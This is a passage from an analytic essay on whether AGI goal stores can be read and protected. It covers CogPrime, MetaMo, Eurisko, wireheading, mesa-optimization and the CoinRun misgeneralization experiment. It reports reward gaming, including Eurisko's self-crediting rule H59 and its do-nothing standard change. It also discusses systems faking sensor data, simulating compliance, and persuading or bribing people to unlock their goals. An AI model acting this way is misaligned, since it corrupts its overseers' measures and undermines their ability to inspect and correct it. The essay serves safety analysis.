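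Goertzel illustrates the whole sequence with an imagined conversation in which a teacher asks a finished CogPrime agent to use blocks to build something the teacher hasn't seen before. The goal of pleasing the teacher receives a lot of currency because the agent has fairly clear ways to fulfil it. The goal of gaining knowledge receives less because it is not immediately relevant. PLN links possible activities to the subgoal of building something the teacher will like, and the action-selection process uses those links to start the agent building. The agent has learned from experience to try ideas in an internal simulation first, and it has also learned that new concepts often surprise people. Currency therefore flows to the simulator and to a process that blends concepts, which comes up with a "car-man" that has four wheels, a torso and a head.

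When the teacher calls the agent's work beautiful, the agent takes this as a sign that it has pleased the teacher. The processes that contributed to the work receive currency, which makes the agent more likely to use them again. The agent would learn the same lesson if the teacher were only being polite. Whether it ends up wanting to please people or merely to hear praise depends on how well it understands the difference.

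### Editing the weights

An example with invented numbers shows the control that this design offers people. Suppose the goal "please the teacher" has a weight of 0.6 and "find novelty" has a weight of 0.4. Procedure A, building a neat copy of a tower that the teacher has already praised, scores 0.8 for pleasing the teacher and 0.1 for novelty. Procedure B, building something strange, scores 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its goal's weight and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52 for A and 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54 for B, so the agent chooses B.

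If the teacher would rather have the tower, an engineer can raise the first weight to 0.7 and lower the second to 0.3.

| Weight of "please the teacher" | Weight of "find novelty" | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.48 | A |

The edit changed two numbers and the agent's behaviour changed to match, without anyone having to retrain the agent or find the habit responsible for the strange buildings. In theory, then, CogPrime's ubergoals pass all three tests for an explicit goal.

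But the agent's choice also depends on its estimates of how well each action serves each goal, which it learns for itself and revises constantly. If it lowered its estimate of how well B serves novelty from 0.9 to 0.84, B's score would drop to about 0.516, and A would win with the original weights still in place. An inspector who read only the weights would see no change when the behaviour changed. To predict what the agent will do, the inspector needs the learned links between actions and goals as well as the goals themselves, and a mature system would have an enormous number of these links. Some would involve programs evolved by MOSES, which may be hard for people to read.

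The simple sum also leaves out how currency is divided among goals. In the example with the blocks, a goal's share depended on how relevant it seemed and whether there were clear ways to pursue it. That is a sensible way to divide attention between pleasing a teacher and gaining knowledge. It is more worrying for a goal such as avoiding harm to people, which matters most when the system hasn't noticed that anyone is in danger. Such a goal could have a high weight and still receive little attention when it is most needed. Designers could perhaps reserve currency for it, but the overview doesn't provide for this.

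Goertzel writes that the meaning of a cognitive schematic is not entirely contained in its logical form and "resides largely in the activity patterns" that ECAN produces. He considers this a strength. CogPrime keeps explicit and implicit knowledge in one network so that they can help each other, whereas CLARION stores them separately. But relying on activity patterns makes the system harder to inspect, because reading a statement does not reveal everything it does.

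### What protects the ubergoals

The 2012 overview describes no mechanism for protecting any goal from change. "Pre-programmed" indicates where the ubergoals come from, but not whether they must stay fixed. Goertzel and Pitt discussed whether top goals should be immutable and left the question open.

Keeping goals in the general network makes the gap more serious. PLN revises truth values, ECAN shifts importance between Atoms, and a forgetting process removes Atoms that the system could regenerate from others. Any protection would have to restrict these processes. An engineer could easily make the Atom for "please the teacher" read-only. But the Atom gets its meaning from its links to what the system knows about teachers and pleasure, and locking all those links would prevent the system from learning anything about either.

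Goertzel also expected a sufficiently advanced CogPrime to improve itself radically. People could teach it mathematics and computer science until it understood its own design, and it could then invent new algorithms and prove theorems about which would best serve its goals. By then it would also know how to replace the lock on its goals, since the lock is software too.

In a later essay, *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel treats the freedom to revise goals as an advantage. A typical learning system has a hard-coded reward function, but OpenCog can store the function as ordinary content and let the system refine it, partly through activity that isn't directed at any goal. He is scornful of wiring such assumptions deep into an AI's infrastructure, so the lack of a lock on goals is probably not an oversight. He still wanted some stability, and in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems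 with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) he looks for it in metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change.

### More ethical than any human

Goertzel rests his case for CogPrime partly on the claim that an AGI should be able to behave far more ethically than any human being, and do so reliably, if it has a "commonsensically ethical goal system" and pursues it by rigorous uncertain inference. He thinks it is infeasible to guarantee this, and adds that no human comes with such a guarantee either.

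His first reason is that a typical CogPrime system would have more consistent and less confused motives than a person, because it would mostly choose the actions that seemed most likely to achieve its goals. The second is that it would have a good upbringing. Its builders would give it goals that fit ordinary human ethics, perhaps written in plain language, and compassionate, intelligent people would then raise it in a virtual or physical school. He expects the system to arrive at its own version of common human ethics, at an adult level or beyond, because intelligence adapts to its surroundings and people interpret language through their past experience.

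Consistency helps prevent one familiar kind of wrongdoing, where people fail to do what they know they should, but it doesn't help if a system has the wrong goal. The claim avoids this problem by assuming the goals are ethical to begin with. Yet Goertzel had written two years earlier that explicit statements capture hardly any of human value, and his new proposal relies on schooling to supply the rest.

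The argument from schooling has its own difficulty. Human children bring a great deal to school with them, and Goertzel and Pitt argued in the same year that empathy begins with an infant's bodily contact with its parents. If they are right about that, the same lessons might have quite different effects on a machine. A robot might learn to predict what its teachers approve of without coming to care about it. (People do this too, of course, but schools can usually count on some fellow feeling to start with.)

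No experiment supports the claim. Goertzel says his team had not developed any CogPrime system far enough for experiments with its ethics to be meaningful. He adds that working on the detailed design of the goal system had not weakened his belief. He also concedes that he has argued for most of his claims heuristically and has not rigorously demonstrated them. The ethical claim is best read as a statement of his hopes for the design.

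### Virtual dogs and Dörner's demands

The team built much smaller systems. In 2007 and 2008, a variant of OpenCog controlled dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned behaviours by imitation and reinforcement, responded to simple questions and commands in English, and explored on their own, using what they remembered to guide later learning. Goertzel says their intelligence was not closely comparable to that of real dogs. In 2009 and 2010, the team used OpenCog to control a Nao, a small commercial humanoid robot, but connected the software to the robot's senses and movements in what he calls an extremely simplistic way. By 2012, the team was working on characters in a game world inspired by Minecraft. The characters were supposed to learn, for example, to build steps to reach a high object after watching another character do it.

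These characters had demands for energy, certainty and affiliation, and did not have "be friendly" at the top of their goal systems. The demands came from Dörner's Psi theory, in which a mind tries to keep each demand within an acceptable range. When one falls too low, this creates an urge to correct it. For example, a character short of energy looks for food, and one short of certainty explores. The theory also includes modulators, such as arousal and the level of detail at which the mind works, which affect how the mind pursues a goal but not the goal itself. OpenCog's version of the theory is called OpenPsi.

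Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that the team didn't choose these demands to promote friendliness. The demand for affiliation comes closest to doing so, because it gives the character a reason to spend time with others. But the character could satisfy it without caring about their welfare, for example by following someone who would rather be left alone.

The characters ran on stored demands, but Goertzel reports that his team had tested the combination of PLN and ECAN for handling goals "only in fairly simple cases in the virtual world". Neither his overview nor his paper with Pitt reports a test that measured friendliness.

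The overview proposes a long list of tasks for a robot preschool, and a few of them are relevant here. In the empathy task, Itamar is upset because someone has knocked down his tower, and the robot should "express and display" the same emotion. A robot could pass by displaying the right facial expression. In the self-control task, nasty visitors knock down the robot's own towers and call it a bad boy, and the robot must go on thinking that it is a good robot. This is probably healthy in a preschool, but it would be worrying if a powerful machine kept thinking well of itself when its critics were right.

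Goertzel also notes that CogPrime is hard to test meaningfully until nearly all of it is built and working together. He thinks a system that could handle the conversation about the blocks would not be that far from adult human intelligence, and that profound self-modification could follow fairly soon after the system reaches human level. If he is right on all three points, people would have little time between the first informative test of the system's ethics and the stage at which a bad result would be dangerous.

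### Hyperon and MetaMo

Goertzel's group later rebuilt the software. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he presents OpenCog Hyperon as a significantly improved version of OpenCog, with an Atomspace that can run across many computers. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) calls CogPrime the new framework's "historical default cognitive model". The architecture now planned for Hyperon is called PRIMUS.

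The newest work on motivation is on a framework called MetaMo, which Ruiting Lian and Goertzel connected to OpenPsi in a paper for the 2025 AGI conference. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) applies MetaMo to agents that mainly talk. It objects that most such agents rely on large language models, programs trained to produce text, whose motives are at best implicit in their instructions and training. Mikeda and Goertzel want motivation to be stored as "inspectable control structure", meaning variables that constrain what the agent does, rather than text the agent can generate about itself.

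The needs are adapted to conversation. Instead of energy, the agent tracks competence, uncertainty, affiliation, care for the user and "legitimacy", which covers ethical and safety boundaries. As in Psi theory, it tries to keep each need within a target range instead of maximizing it. Mikeda and Goertzel do not want an agent that tries to maximize its nurturing forever, like "some pathological caretaker". The agent also chooses a named type of action before it produces any words. For example, if a distressed student opens a session with the meditation guide that Mikeda and Goertzel propose, the agent's need to provide care rises sharply, and it might select "Empathize-then-GuideBreath". A log can then record which needs and which choice led to the sentence the student read.

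The agent chooses between actions using a more elaborate version of the sum in the tower example. For each goal, it takes the geometric mean of the scores for the considerations in favour of the action. A weak consideration lowers this more than it would lower an ordinary average, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 instead of 0.5. The agent then multiplies the result by (1 − *D*) for every objection, where *D* is the strength of the objection from 0 to 1, and by the goal's weight. Finally, it adds up the results for all the goals.

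Mikeda and Goertzel say that the objections let safety concerns act much like a veto. In their formula, however, each objection reduces only the contribution of the goal it belongs to. Suppose, using invented figures, that competence has a weight of 0.5, curiosity 0.3 and legitimacy 0.2, and that an action scores 0.9 on the first two but meets an objection of full strength under legitimacy. Its total is 0.45 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.72. A harmless alternative that scores 0.6 on all three goals gets 0.60 and loses. For a real veto, the designers would have to enter the same objection under every goal or apply it to the total. This flaw would be easy to fix, and an outsider can find it by reading the rule, which is a point in favour of writing such rules down.

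Above the ordinary goals, MetaMo has two "overgoals". Individuation favours continuity, a stable identity and respect for safety limits, while self-transcendence favours exploration and growth. Both come from a theory of intelligence that Goertzel discusses in *Open-Ended Motivations*. He argues there that a machine whose goal is to cover the universe with paperclips would destroy its own individuality, so it should be classified as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb, rather than as a general intelligence. This is no more reassuring than Waser's redefinition of intelligence. Goertzel also writes that it will generally be infeasible to predict which goals an open-ended intelligence will seem to pursue after it transcends itself. Reading such a system's current goals would then reveal little about its later ones.

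MetaMo's answer to instability is a mathematical condition. Let *x* and *y* be two possible motivational states, each consisting of goals and modulators, and let *F* be the update that turns one state into the next. The condition is

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*) + *ε*, with *c* < 1

where *d* measures the distance between two states and *ε* is a small allowance. With *c* = 0.8 and *ε* = 0.01, for instance, two states that start a distance of 1 apart can be at most about 0.15 apart after ten updates, and in the long run the limit approaches 0.05. A small disturbance therefore can't grow into a large difference over a few cycles.

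This property is useful, but it concerns only how far apart the states are, so an update that led steadily towards bad goals could also satisfy the condition. If the condition held everywhere, two agents that received the same inputs would end up with nearly the same goals, however different their starting goals were. The designers' choice of starting goals would then matter less than their choice of *F*. Mikeda and Goertzel also acknowledge that they have not finished connecting the condition to their scoring rule.

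Mikeda and Goertzel present the paper as an architectural synthesis, not a complete implemented system, and report no experiments, so it doesn't supply the missing test of friendliness. The Hyperon project's forum page *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to public code and names ethical alignment as one of the framework's aims, but they describe their own representation of values and legitimacy as "underformalized". They also raise the concern, which applies to every design of this kind, that a system might learn to simulate compliance with its explicit goals while optimizing something else. They would keep records of the agent's states and actions open to audit. An auditor would have to compare the states with the actions, because the stored goals could look correct even if the system were only simulating compliance.

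## Reading and protecting a goal store

The third premise was that people can read the stated goals and protect them. It combines four abilities, and a design can provide some of them without the others:

- Access: a person can open the goal store and look at an entry.
- Comprehension: the person grasps what the entry will make the system do.
- Detection: the person notices a harmful change in time to act on it.
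- Protection: something prevents the change.

A sealed chip could protect a goal that nobody can read. A checksum (a short number calculated from a file, which changes when the file does) could show that someone had edited the file, but not whether the edit was harmful.

### One entry in the store

Suppose a mature system like CogPrime has the top-level goal "keep people safe". Access to the goal store depends mostly on passwords and permissions. An engineer can open it and see the goal and its weight, while outsiders can look only if the owner lets them.

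Understanding the entry is much harder. "Keep people safe" is three words long, but the system acts on whatever it has linked to "people" and "safe", which could be thousands of concepts. An inspector would want to know whether the system would stop a climber from climbing, or overrule a patient who refuses treatment. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), points out that a machine told to make all people happy could satisfy the order by killing everyone, because no unhappy people would remain. "Keep people safe" has the same loophole, and an inspector can't tell from the wording whether the system would use it.

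Douglas Lenat tried to deal with ambiguity when he built Eurisko, a program that invented concepts and rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets for a war game. *EURISKO* (1983) lists six readings of the statement that the size of ships is large. It could mean, for instance, that every ship is large, that there are many ships, or that the program's data about ships takes up a lot of memory. Lenat gave each meaning its own place in the program and, when the statement was entered, settled which one applied. This works if the person entering the statement has thought of the possible meanings, but it helps less with concepts that a system forms for itself.

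MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) describes the common view that people can inspect logical rules more easily than neural networks, and considers how far this advantage extends. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by probabilities) with two hundred nodes. MIRI was less sure that the rules would still be easier to understand with a hundred thousand of each, since people can at least query the network for its beliefs about some topic X. A commenter on the paper's forum copy objected that this assumes the network has a node corresponding exactly to what people mean by X. The same problem would arise if an engineer asked the system whether a certain person was safe, because an honest yes might rely on a different sense of "safe" from the engineer's.

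Understanding a goal store also depends on the tools used to inspect it. MIRI mentions Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship shot down partly because its missile system had an unclear display. An inspector with access to every concept behind a goal would still need a display that picked out the few that mattered for a particular decision.

Harmful changes are difficult to detect because they need not touch the goal's entry. In Eurisko, the description of an energy gun pointed to a more general description of weapon types. Editing the general description also changed what the program would conclude about energy guns, but this had no visible effect until the program next used the edited description. Lenat valued this arrangement because nobody had to trace the consequences of an edit by hand, but it makes inspection harder. If the system narrowed its concept of a person, the goal "keep people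 safe" would cover fewer people, and a checksum on the goal's entry would stay the same.

Checking the linked concepts as well would take a lot of work. As an invented example, suppose the goal depends on 5,000 concepts, the system revises 1 percent of them each day, and a person needs 15 minutes to judge each revision. Reviewing the 50 daily revisions for this one goal would take twelve and a half hours. Software could discard the trivial revisions, but people would then have to trust the software to identify them correctly.

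Protection runs into the difficulty that came up with CogPrime: nobody can lock all the linked concepts without stopping the system from learning.

### What Lenat found in his own program

Eurisko wrote new rules of thumb and scored the worth of each out of 1,000. One of the first, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat recalls that "quite excitedly, we examined it and could not understand at first" what made it so good. By monitoring it, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

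Lenat could read all of H59, which was written in a language he had designed to make such rules natural and compact. Reading the rule was not enough to understand it, and he learned what it did by watching it run. He noticed it because its score was so high, so a rule that gave itself less credit might have lasted much longer.

Eurisko was difficult to protect because its rules could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Eurisko also once produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, this rule was one of the first it eliminated.

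H59 was a rule, not a goal, but it corrupted the scores Eurisko used to judge its own rules. Lenat was also well placed to inspect the system. During the war-game project he reviewed the results about every twelve hours of machine time and threw out rules he considered invalid. People inspecting a mature AGI would have far more to read, and probably less time.

### More readers

Goertzel and Pitt want more inspectors. They cite Linus's law, a maxim of open-source programming: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In their experience of software development, it is very hard for a closed project to get as much criticism as a public one.

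Public scrutiny is good for finding faults in a design, such as the objections in MetaMo that fail to work as a veto. It is less useful for checking a goal like "keep people safe", because the public code would contain the starting goals and the learning programs but not what a particular system had learned about people since it started running. To check that, outsiders would need access to the running system's memory.

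Openness also carries a risk, because someone who copies the project can replace its goals, and a readable store makes this easier. Goertzel and Pitt admit that a malevolent group could build something terribly dangerous from public code. They answer that terrorists have so far made little use of dangerous technical knowledge that is already public, and that a secret project can be taken over or betrayed by one of its members. They favour openness on balance but say that nobody can weigh these risks rigorously.

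Goertzel and Pitt take from Omohundro the idea of a society of AGIs with roughly similar ethics, whose members could correct one that began to go wrong. The AGIs would do this better if they could easily read one another's minds. Cyc, a later project of Lenat's, is ideal for this purpose because it expresses all its knowledge in logic with a standard set of concepts, so any copy could follow another copy's reasoning fairly easily. But Goertzel and Pitt add that most AGI researchers doubt that a fully explicit system could ever reach advanced AGI with a feasible amount of computing power.

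Few AGI researchers expected the design best suited to mutual inspection to succeed. OpenCog, which Goertzel and Pitt were building, combines explicit logic with patterns more like those in a neural network. Each copy would also learn many concepts of its own, and some might have no compact translation into words or perceptions that the copies share. The copies would therefore need a translation mechanism to inspect one another. The designers planned one, called Psynese, but had not yet implemented it in 2012.

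They also recognise that if one member of the society became much more intelligent very quickly while its ethics changed, the others might be powerless to stop it. A shared mistake would cause trouble even without such a rapid change. If every member had learned that safe people are people who stay indoors, the society would treat this as normal and might "correct" any member that let people go out. Unless human inspectors could read the goal store themselves, they would also have to rely on what the machines reported about each other.

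### Locks, separate parts and networks

A designer can protect a goal by making it read-only, so that the system's ordinary processes can use it but not change it. This should work well against accidents, such as a forgetting process that deletes the wrong item. The designer can also give trusted people a key so that they can correct the goal.

Another method is to move the goal, or the code that applies it, into a separate component. Lenat's meta-level was a small example, and GOLEM relies on a fixed component to evaluate possible futures. The separate component can be small enough for people to check thoroughly, but it still needs information about the world. If a fixed component scores how safe people are using reports from the changing part of the system, an error in those reports will make the score wrong even if the component works perfectly.

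Goertzel and Pitt suggest embedding the goal in a network of related concepts whose influence could outlast the goal's entry in the store. They also hope that OpenCog's learned patterns of attention, which fade slowly, would resist unethical replacement goals if the system had first been taught ethically. They note that the effect of embedding may depend largely on the architecture.

The same resistance would also hinder the designers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 percent of the goal's influence on behaviour comes through the entry and 60 percent through the surrounding concepts and habits. A vandal who deletes the entry removes only 40 percent of the influence. But if the system has learned to keep people safe by confining them, an engineer who rewrites the entry to correct this also changes only 40 percent. Embedding the goal more deeply reduces both figures equally, so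 it obstructs engineers as much as vandals. A lock at least keeps out people who don't have the key, although the key can be stolen.

Embedding also weakens the case for calling the goal explicit. If a goal were so well embedded that editing its entry had no effect, it would fail the editing test, and reading the entry would reveal little about what the system would do.

None of this rules out embedding. An engineer could retrain the surrounding concepts along with the entry, and slow correction may be worth accepting in exchange for protection against accidental loss. Slow correction is a bigger drawback at the beginning, when the designers are most likely to find that they wrote the wrong goal.

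### Wireheading

These methods guard a goal against deletion or rewriting, but a system could also leave the goal alone and tamper with its measure of success, which is called wireheading. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner wired rats' brains so that pressing a lever stimulated the reward area. According to Yampolskiy, the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, lost interest in food and water, and eventually died.

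Yampolskiy knew of only two historical examples in machines, both from Eurisko. In one, a rule claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. In the other, the program changed its standards one night so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning.

A system that judged how safe people were by counting injury reports could wirehead by blocking the reports. It could also feed its own sensors a false scene in which nobody gets hurt, or change its concept of injury. In each case, the goal "Keep people safe" would remain in the store with its wording and weight unchanged.

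Yampolskiy surveyed the defences that people had proposed:

| Defence | How it would work | Yampolskiy's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or hardwire the measure | The system cannot reach the code that scores it | Likely to work below human level; a superintelligence would probably break in or get help |
| Reset the measure | Any change expires after a short time | The system could make one temporary change after another |
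| Revulsion | Designers make the system averse to changing its measure | Much the same weaknesses as hiding it |
| Indifference | Designers adjust the measure so that the system does not care about changes to it | The system could get around this indirectly or through others |
| Linked minds | An unaffected mind spots and corrects a wireheading one | May succeed |
| Competition | Machines that wirehead fall behind those that do not | A superintelligence may have no rivals |
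| Learned measure | The system works out from observation which measure to use | It may learn to value the wrong thing |
| Link to the real world | The measure refers to the state of the world instead of a stand-in for it | Not obvious how to do it |

Many researchers believed that a sufficiently advanced machine would need no such defence because it would refuse to wirehead. Yampolskiy quotes Omohundro's example of a chess machine that wants to win as many games as possible and keeps a count of its wins. The machine could raise the count without playing. But if it correctly represents what winning a game is, it will predict that a version of itself that does this would win fewer games, and it will reject the change. This applies the argument about Gandhi and the pill to the measure of success.

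Yampolskiy replies that the machine cannot predict perfectly. He supposes that a superintelligent machine makes trillions of decisions a second, and concludes that even if it judged the consequences of changing itself correctly 99 percent of the time, it would "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

That calculation overstates the risk. Very few of those trillions of decisions would be about whether to alter the measure of success, and a machine that knew it was wrong once in a hundred times could decline nearly all such alterations. A better argument is Yampolskiy's version of the Gandhi story, in which a real agent finds a pill without a label and has to work out what it does. Gandhi could refuse all unlabelled pills, but a system that improves itself has to accept some changes without being told their effects.

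Yampolskiy concludes that wireheading "remains an unsolved problem" in rational, self-improving systems above a certain capacity. His argument supports that modest conclusion. The researchers who expected machines to refuse to wirehead relied on the machines predicting correctly and representing the goal correctly, and a goal store guarantees neither. He suggests profiling a machine's behaviour to detect tampering, whether by the machine itself or by an enemy who has captured a military robot, which is roughly how Lenat caught H59.

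### Goertzel's case against fixed parts

In his December 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel considers four common ways to keep a self-modifying system's goals as its designers want them:

- make part of the system immutable;
- put "guardrails" in its motivational system;
- appoint another AI as its guardian, to intervene if its goals change for the worse;
- have several AIs watch one another.

He has a "strong feeling" that none of these will be viable for AGI at human level or beyond. He gives his reasons briefly and describes each as a rat's nest of complexity. Some of these reasons are weaker objections to inspection than to immutability.

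His first reason is that when a system has some fixed parts and some highly adaptable ones, the adaptable parts will often end up working around the fixed ones. This is a strong objection to locking the goal "keep people safe" while the concept of safety keeps changing. It also applies to inspecting only the locked entry, but an inspector can also track changes in the adaptable parts, which designers have to leave unlocked.

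Human values are ambiguous and keep changing, so Goertzel doubts that a precise copy of anyone's goals would be coherent inside an AGI. If he is right, that is a good reason both to leave the goals open to change and to keep inspecting them, because people will need to know when the old wording no longer fits. Ambiguous values also make inspection harder, because inspectors who disagree about what safety requires will disagree about whether a change is harmful.

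The objection about persuasion applies to both locks and inspection. Goertzel expects an AGI to be able to ask, bribe or negotiate with people or other AIs to change its supposedly unchangeable parts. A system that can persuade an engineer to open a lock can presumably persuade an inspector to ignore a warning. Corrupting one keyholder may be enough to open a lock, but if many independent inspectors had access, the system would have to deceive or win over more people. Goertzel and Pitt did not mention this advantage of openness. Goertzel has supported openness about more than code. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Bill Hibbard recalls that he, Goertzel and the roboticist David Hanson helped write a 2016 article calling for transparency about what advanced AI systems are for and how they work.

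Finally, Goertzel argues that involving several parties does not guarantee good behaviour unless they have suitable motives. This applies to human inspectors as well as AI guardians, since a company might prefer not to learn that its most profitable system had changed its goals. The argument is compatible with the society of AGIs that he and Pitt recommended in 2012, because that proposal assumed that the members had similar ethics. There is still some tension between the two positions, since he counted mutual correction among the ways to improve the odds in 2012 but listed mutual watching among the "naive approaches" in 2024.

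His reasons show that each safeguard can fail, which matters most to someone who wants a guarantee. By the standard he and Pitt set in 2012, a safeguard is worth having if it makes a good outcome more likely, and a lock may do that even if the system can eventually get past it. For example, if a system has to bribe an engineer to change its goals, the engineer has a chance to report it.

Goertzel would rely instead on metagoals of "sensible goal management", built into the system's motives and its model of itself. He expects these to bias the system strongly toward managing its goals sensibly, but he does not guarantee that it will. People would still want to read the metagoals and know when they had changed. Both will be harder the more tightly the designers integrate the metagoals with the rest of the system.

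## When learned parts are opaque

The case for a goal store depends on the stored goals governing what the system does. Goertzel and Pitt recommend explicit goal systems but add that such a system gives "no guarantee" that an AGI will actually pursue the goals in it. They write that this depends on the role the goal system plays among the mind's other processes.

CogPrime's learned parts are the most likely to interfere, because nobody writes them and people may be unable to read them. The system relies on them to predict which actions will achieve its goals, so a stored goal affects behaviour only through a good deal of learned machinery.

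### What CogPrime learns

MOSES, the component that evolves programs, writes them in Combo, a minor variant of LISP. It favours shorter programs and puts programs into a standard form, which should make them easier for people to read. A person could probably follow a ten-line Combo program, but it may depend on parts that are harder to read. In one of Goertzel's examples, a program tells a robot to pick up a cup slowly and quietly and hand it to Jim, and a separate network would produce the finger movements.

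For perception and movement he suggested DeSTIN, a deep learning system, which learns from data through many layers of simple units. He thought a robot could do reasonably well with DeSTIN as a "black box" between its mind and its body, but robust intelligence would need a "white box" connection, perhaps with links between nodes in DeSTIN and nodes in the mind's network. Such links would let perception and reasoning guide each other, but a person still couldn't learn from them what any of the nodes meant.

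CogPrime also learns habits of attention. According to Goertzel and Pitt, OpenCog expresses implicit goals as "maps" that record habitual patterns of activity. Suppose a robot has spent months building neat towers. Seeing blocks now draws its attention to tower-building procedures, so those are the ones it considers. The robot tends to build towers even though towers appear nowhere in its goal store.

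Some activity is spontaneous by design. Goertzel thinks it complements goal-directed work, since a robot that has played with blocks for no particular reason will do better when a teacher asks it to build something surprising. He is probably right, but play is by definition behaviour that the stored goals did not select.

### A correct store and a wrong choice

After the engineer's edit to the block-building robot, with weights of 0.7 for "please the teacher" and 0.3 for "find novelty", a neat tower (procedure A) scored 0.59 and a strange building (procedure B) scored 0.48. Now suppose that the robot's perception network mistakes the teacher's raised eyebrows for delight. The robot concludes that strange buildings please her, and raises its estimate of how well B serves that goal from 0.3 to 0.8. B's score becomes

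0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83

and the robot goes back to strange buildings, although nobody has touched the goal store. A much smaller error would have had the same effect, since B wins if the estimate is anything above about 0.46.

The engineer can't fix this by editing the weights again. The robot now rates B as highly as A for pleasing the teacher and far more highly for novelty, so B wins unless novelty has zero weight, in which case they tie.

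A wrong estimate is only one possible explanation for a robot that keeps building strange things while its store tells it to please the teacher. There are three, and they call for different repairs:

- The system has a wrong belief about what serves the goal. It is trying to please the teacher and has misread her face.
- A learned part has an end of its own. While looking for procedures that please the teacher, MOSES may have found one that works to make her raise her eyebrows, because in past cases that went along with praise.
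- The activity bypasses the store. The robot is building from habit or in play, and has not compared any scores.

If the teacher says clearly that she dislikes the buildings, a robot with a wrong belief should lower its estimate and return to towers. A robot with a procedure for getting raised eyebrows will keep trying to get them for as long as it uses that procedure. A robot that acts from habit may already have the right estimates but not use them.

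One of Goertzel's examples of successful reasoning also shows how a wrong belief could spread. A robot in a preschool wants to know whether Bob, a new playmate, will be a regular visitor. MOSES compares earlier visitors and finds that older males wearing ties tend not to become regulars. If Bob is wearing a tuxedo, PLN can reason that a tuxedo is similar fancy dress and extend the rule to him. Each step is sensible, but the rule is based on clothes rather than on why people visit. It would fail if the school hired a teacher who wore ties. An inspector could at least read this rule and correct it, but would find it much harder to correct a belief about faces that existed only in the connection strengths of a perception network.

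Habits can also do damage by limiting which actions the robot considers before it compares any scores. Suppose asking the teacher what she would like scores 0.9 for pleasing her and 0.5 for novelty. Its total would be 0.78, well above the 0.59 the tower scored before the robot misread her face, but the robot won't calculate that total if its attention never turns to asking.

The check Goertzel and Pitt suggested for spontaneous activity would use the same learned predictions, so a robot that had misread the teacher's face could approve an activity that annoyed her.

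### Ends that training can produce

The general argument that a learned part could acquire a goal of its own came seven years after the CogPrime overview, in Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish what a designer or training process has shaped a system to do from what the system itself searches for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it.

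Training is a search of this kind through possible versions of a network for one that does well by a standard the programmers have written. Hubinger and colleagues call this standard the base objective. The network that does best may itself make plans, which would make it an optimizer too. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. Training, rather than the programmers, settles on the mesa-objective, because it gives good results in the situations that come up during training.

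Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers reward it for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so the training can't distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would go to a door and the second would go to a red object. By then the programmers' reward has no influence, because the agent acts on whatever objective it has acquired.

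Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people, who have other aims and sometimes choose not to have children. They call the analogy evocative but don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

MOSES meets the definition of an optimizer because it searches through programs for those that score well on a fitness function. CogPrime could therefore fail to pursue a stored goal in two ways. The fitness function might not capture what the designers meant by "please the teacher", which Hubinger and colleagues would call a failure of outer alignment. Or an evolved program might pursue something that only coincided with high fitness in the cases MOSES tried, which would be a failure of inner alignment.

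There are reasons to doubt that the CogPrime of 2012 would produce many mesa-optimizers in the strict sense. MOSES is biased toward short programs, and planning takes a fair amount of code unless the language has it built in. A perception network mainly classifies what it senses, and Hubinger and colleagues don't generally regard image classifiers as optimizers, though they also describe the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers as very poorly understood. But a learned part can cause trouble without making plans. For example, a program that repeats whatever used to make the teacher raise their eyebrows would also mislead the system.

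A mesa-objective is, by their definition, explicitly represented inside the network. It might pass the three tests for an explicit goal if someone could find it. Storing a goal explicitly therefore helps people only if they know where it is and can read it.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco and colleagues, 2021) showed in an experiment that a correct objective can produce an agent with the wrong aim. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

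The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that when the coin was in the middle of the level, the agent ran to the end and typically ignored it. The agent was still good at the game, but it had learned to reach the wall.

More training of the same kind could hardly have helped. *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, used 100,000 training levels, and in all of them an agent that headed for the end would also find the coin. But Di Langosco and colleagues found that the agent made the mistake less often when they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* reports a different remedy, an agent called ACE that trained on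 the misleading levels and then kept learning in the new ones. ACE generalized correctly to the coin, although it received no reward information in the new levels.

The experiment shows that good results in training, even with a correct reward, may not reveal which of two aims an agent has acquired. It doesn't show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, because a network that had only picked up the habit of moving right and jumping over things would have behaved the same way.

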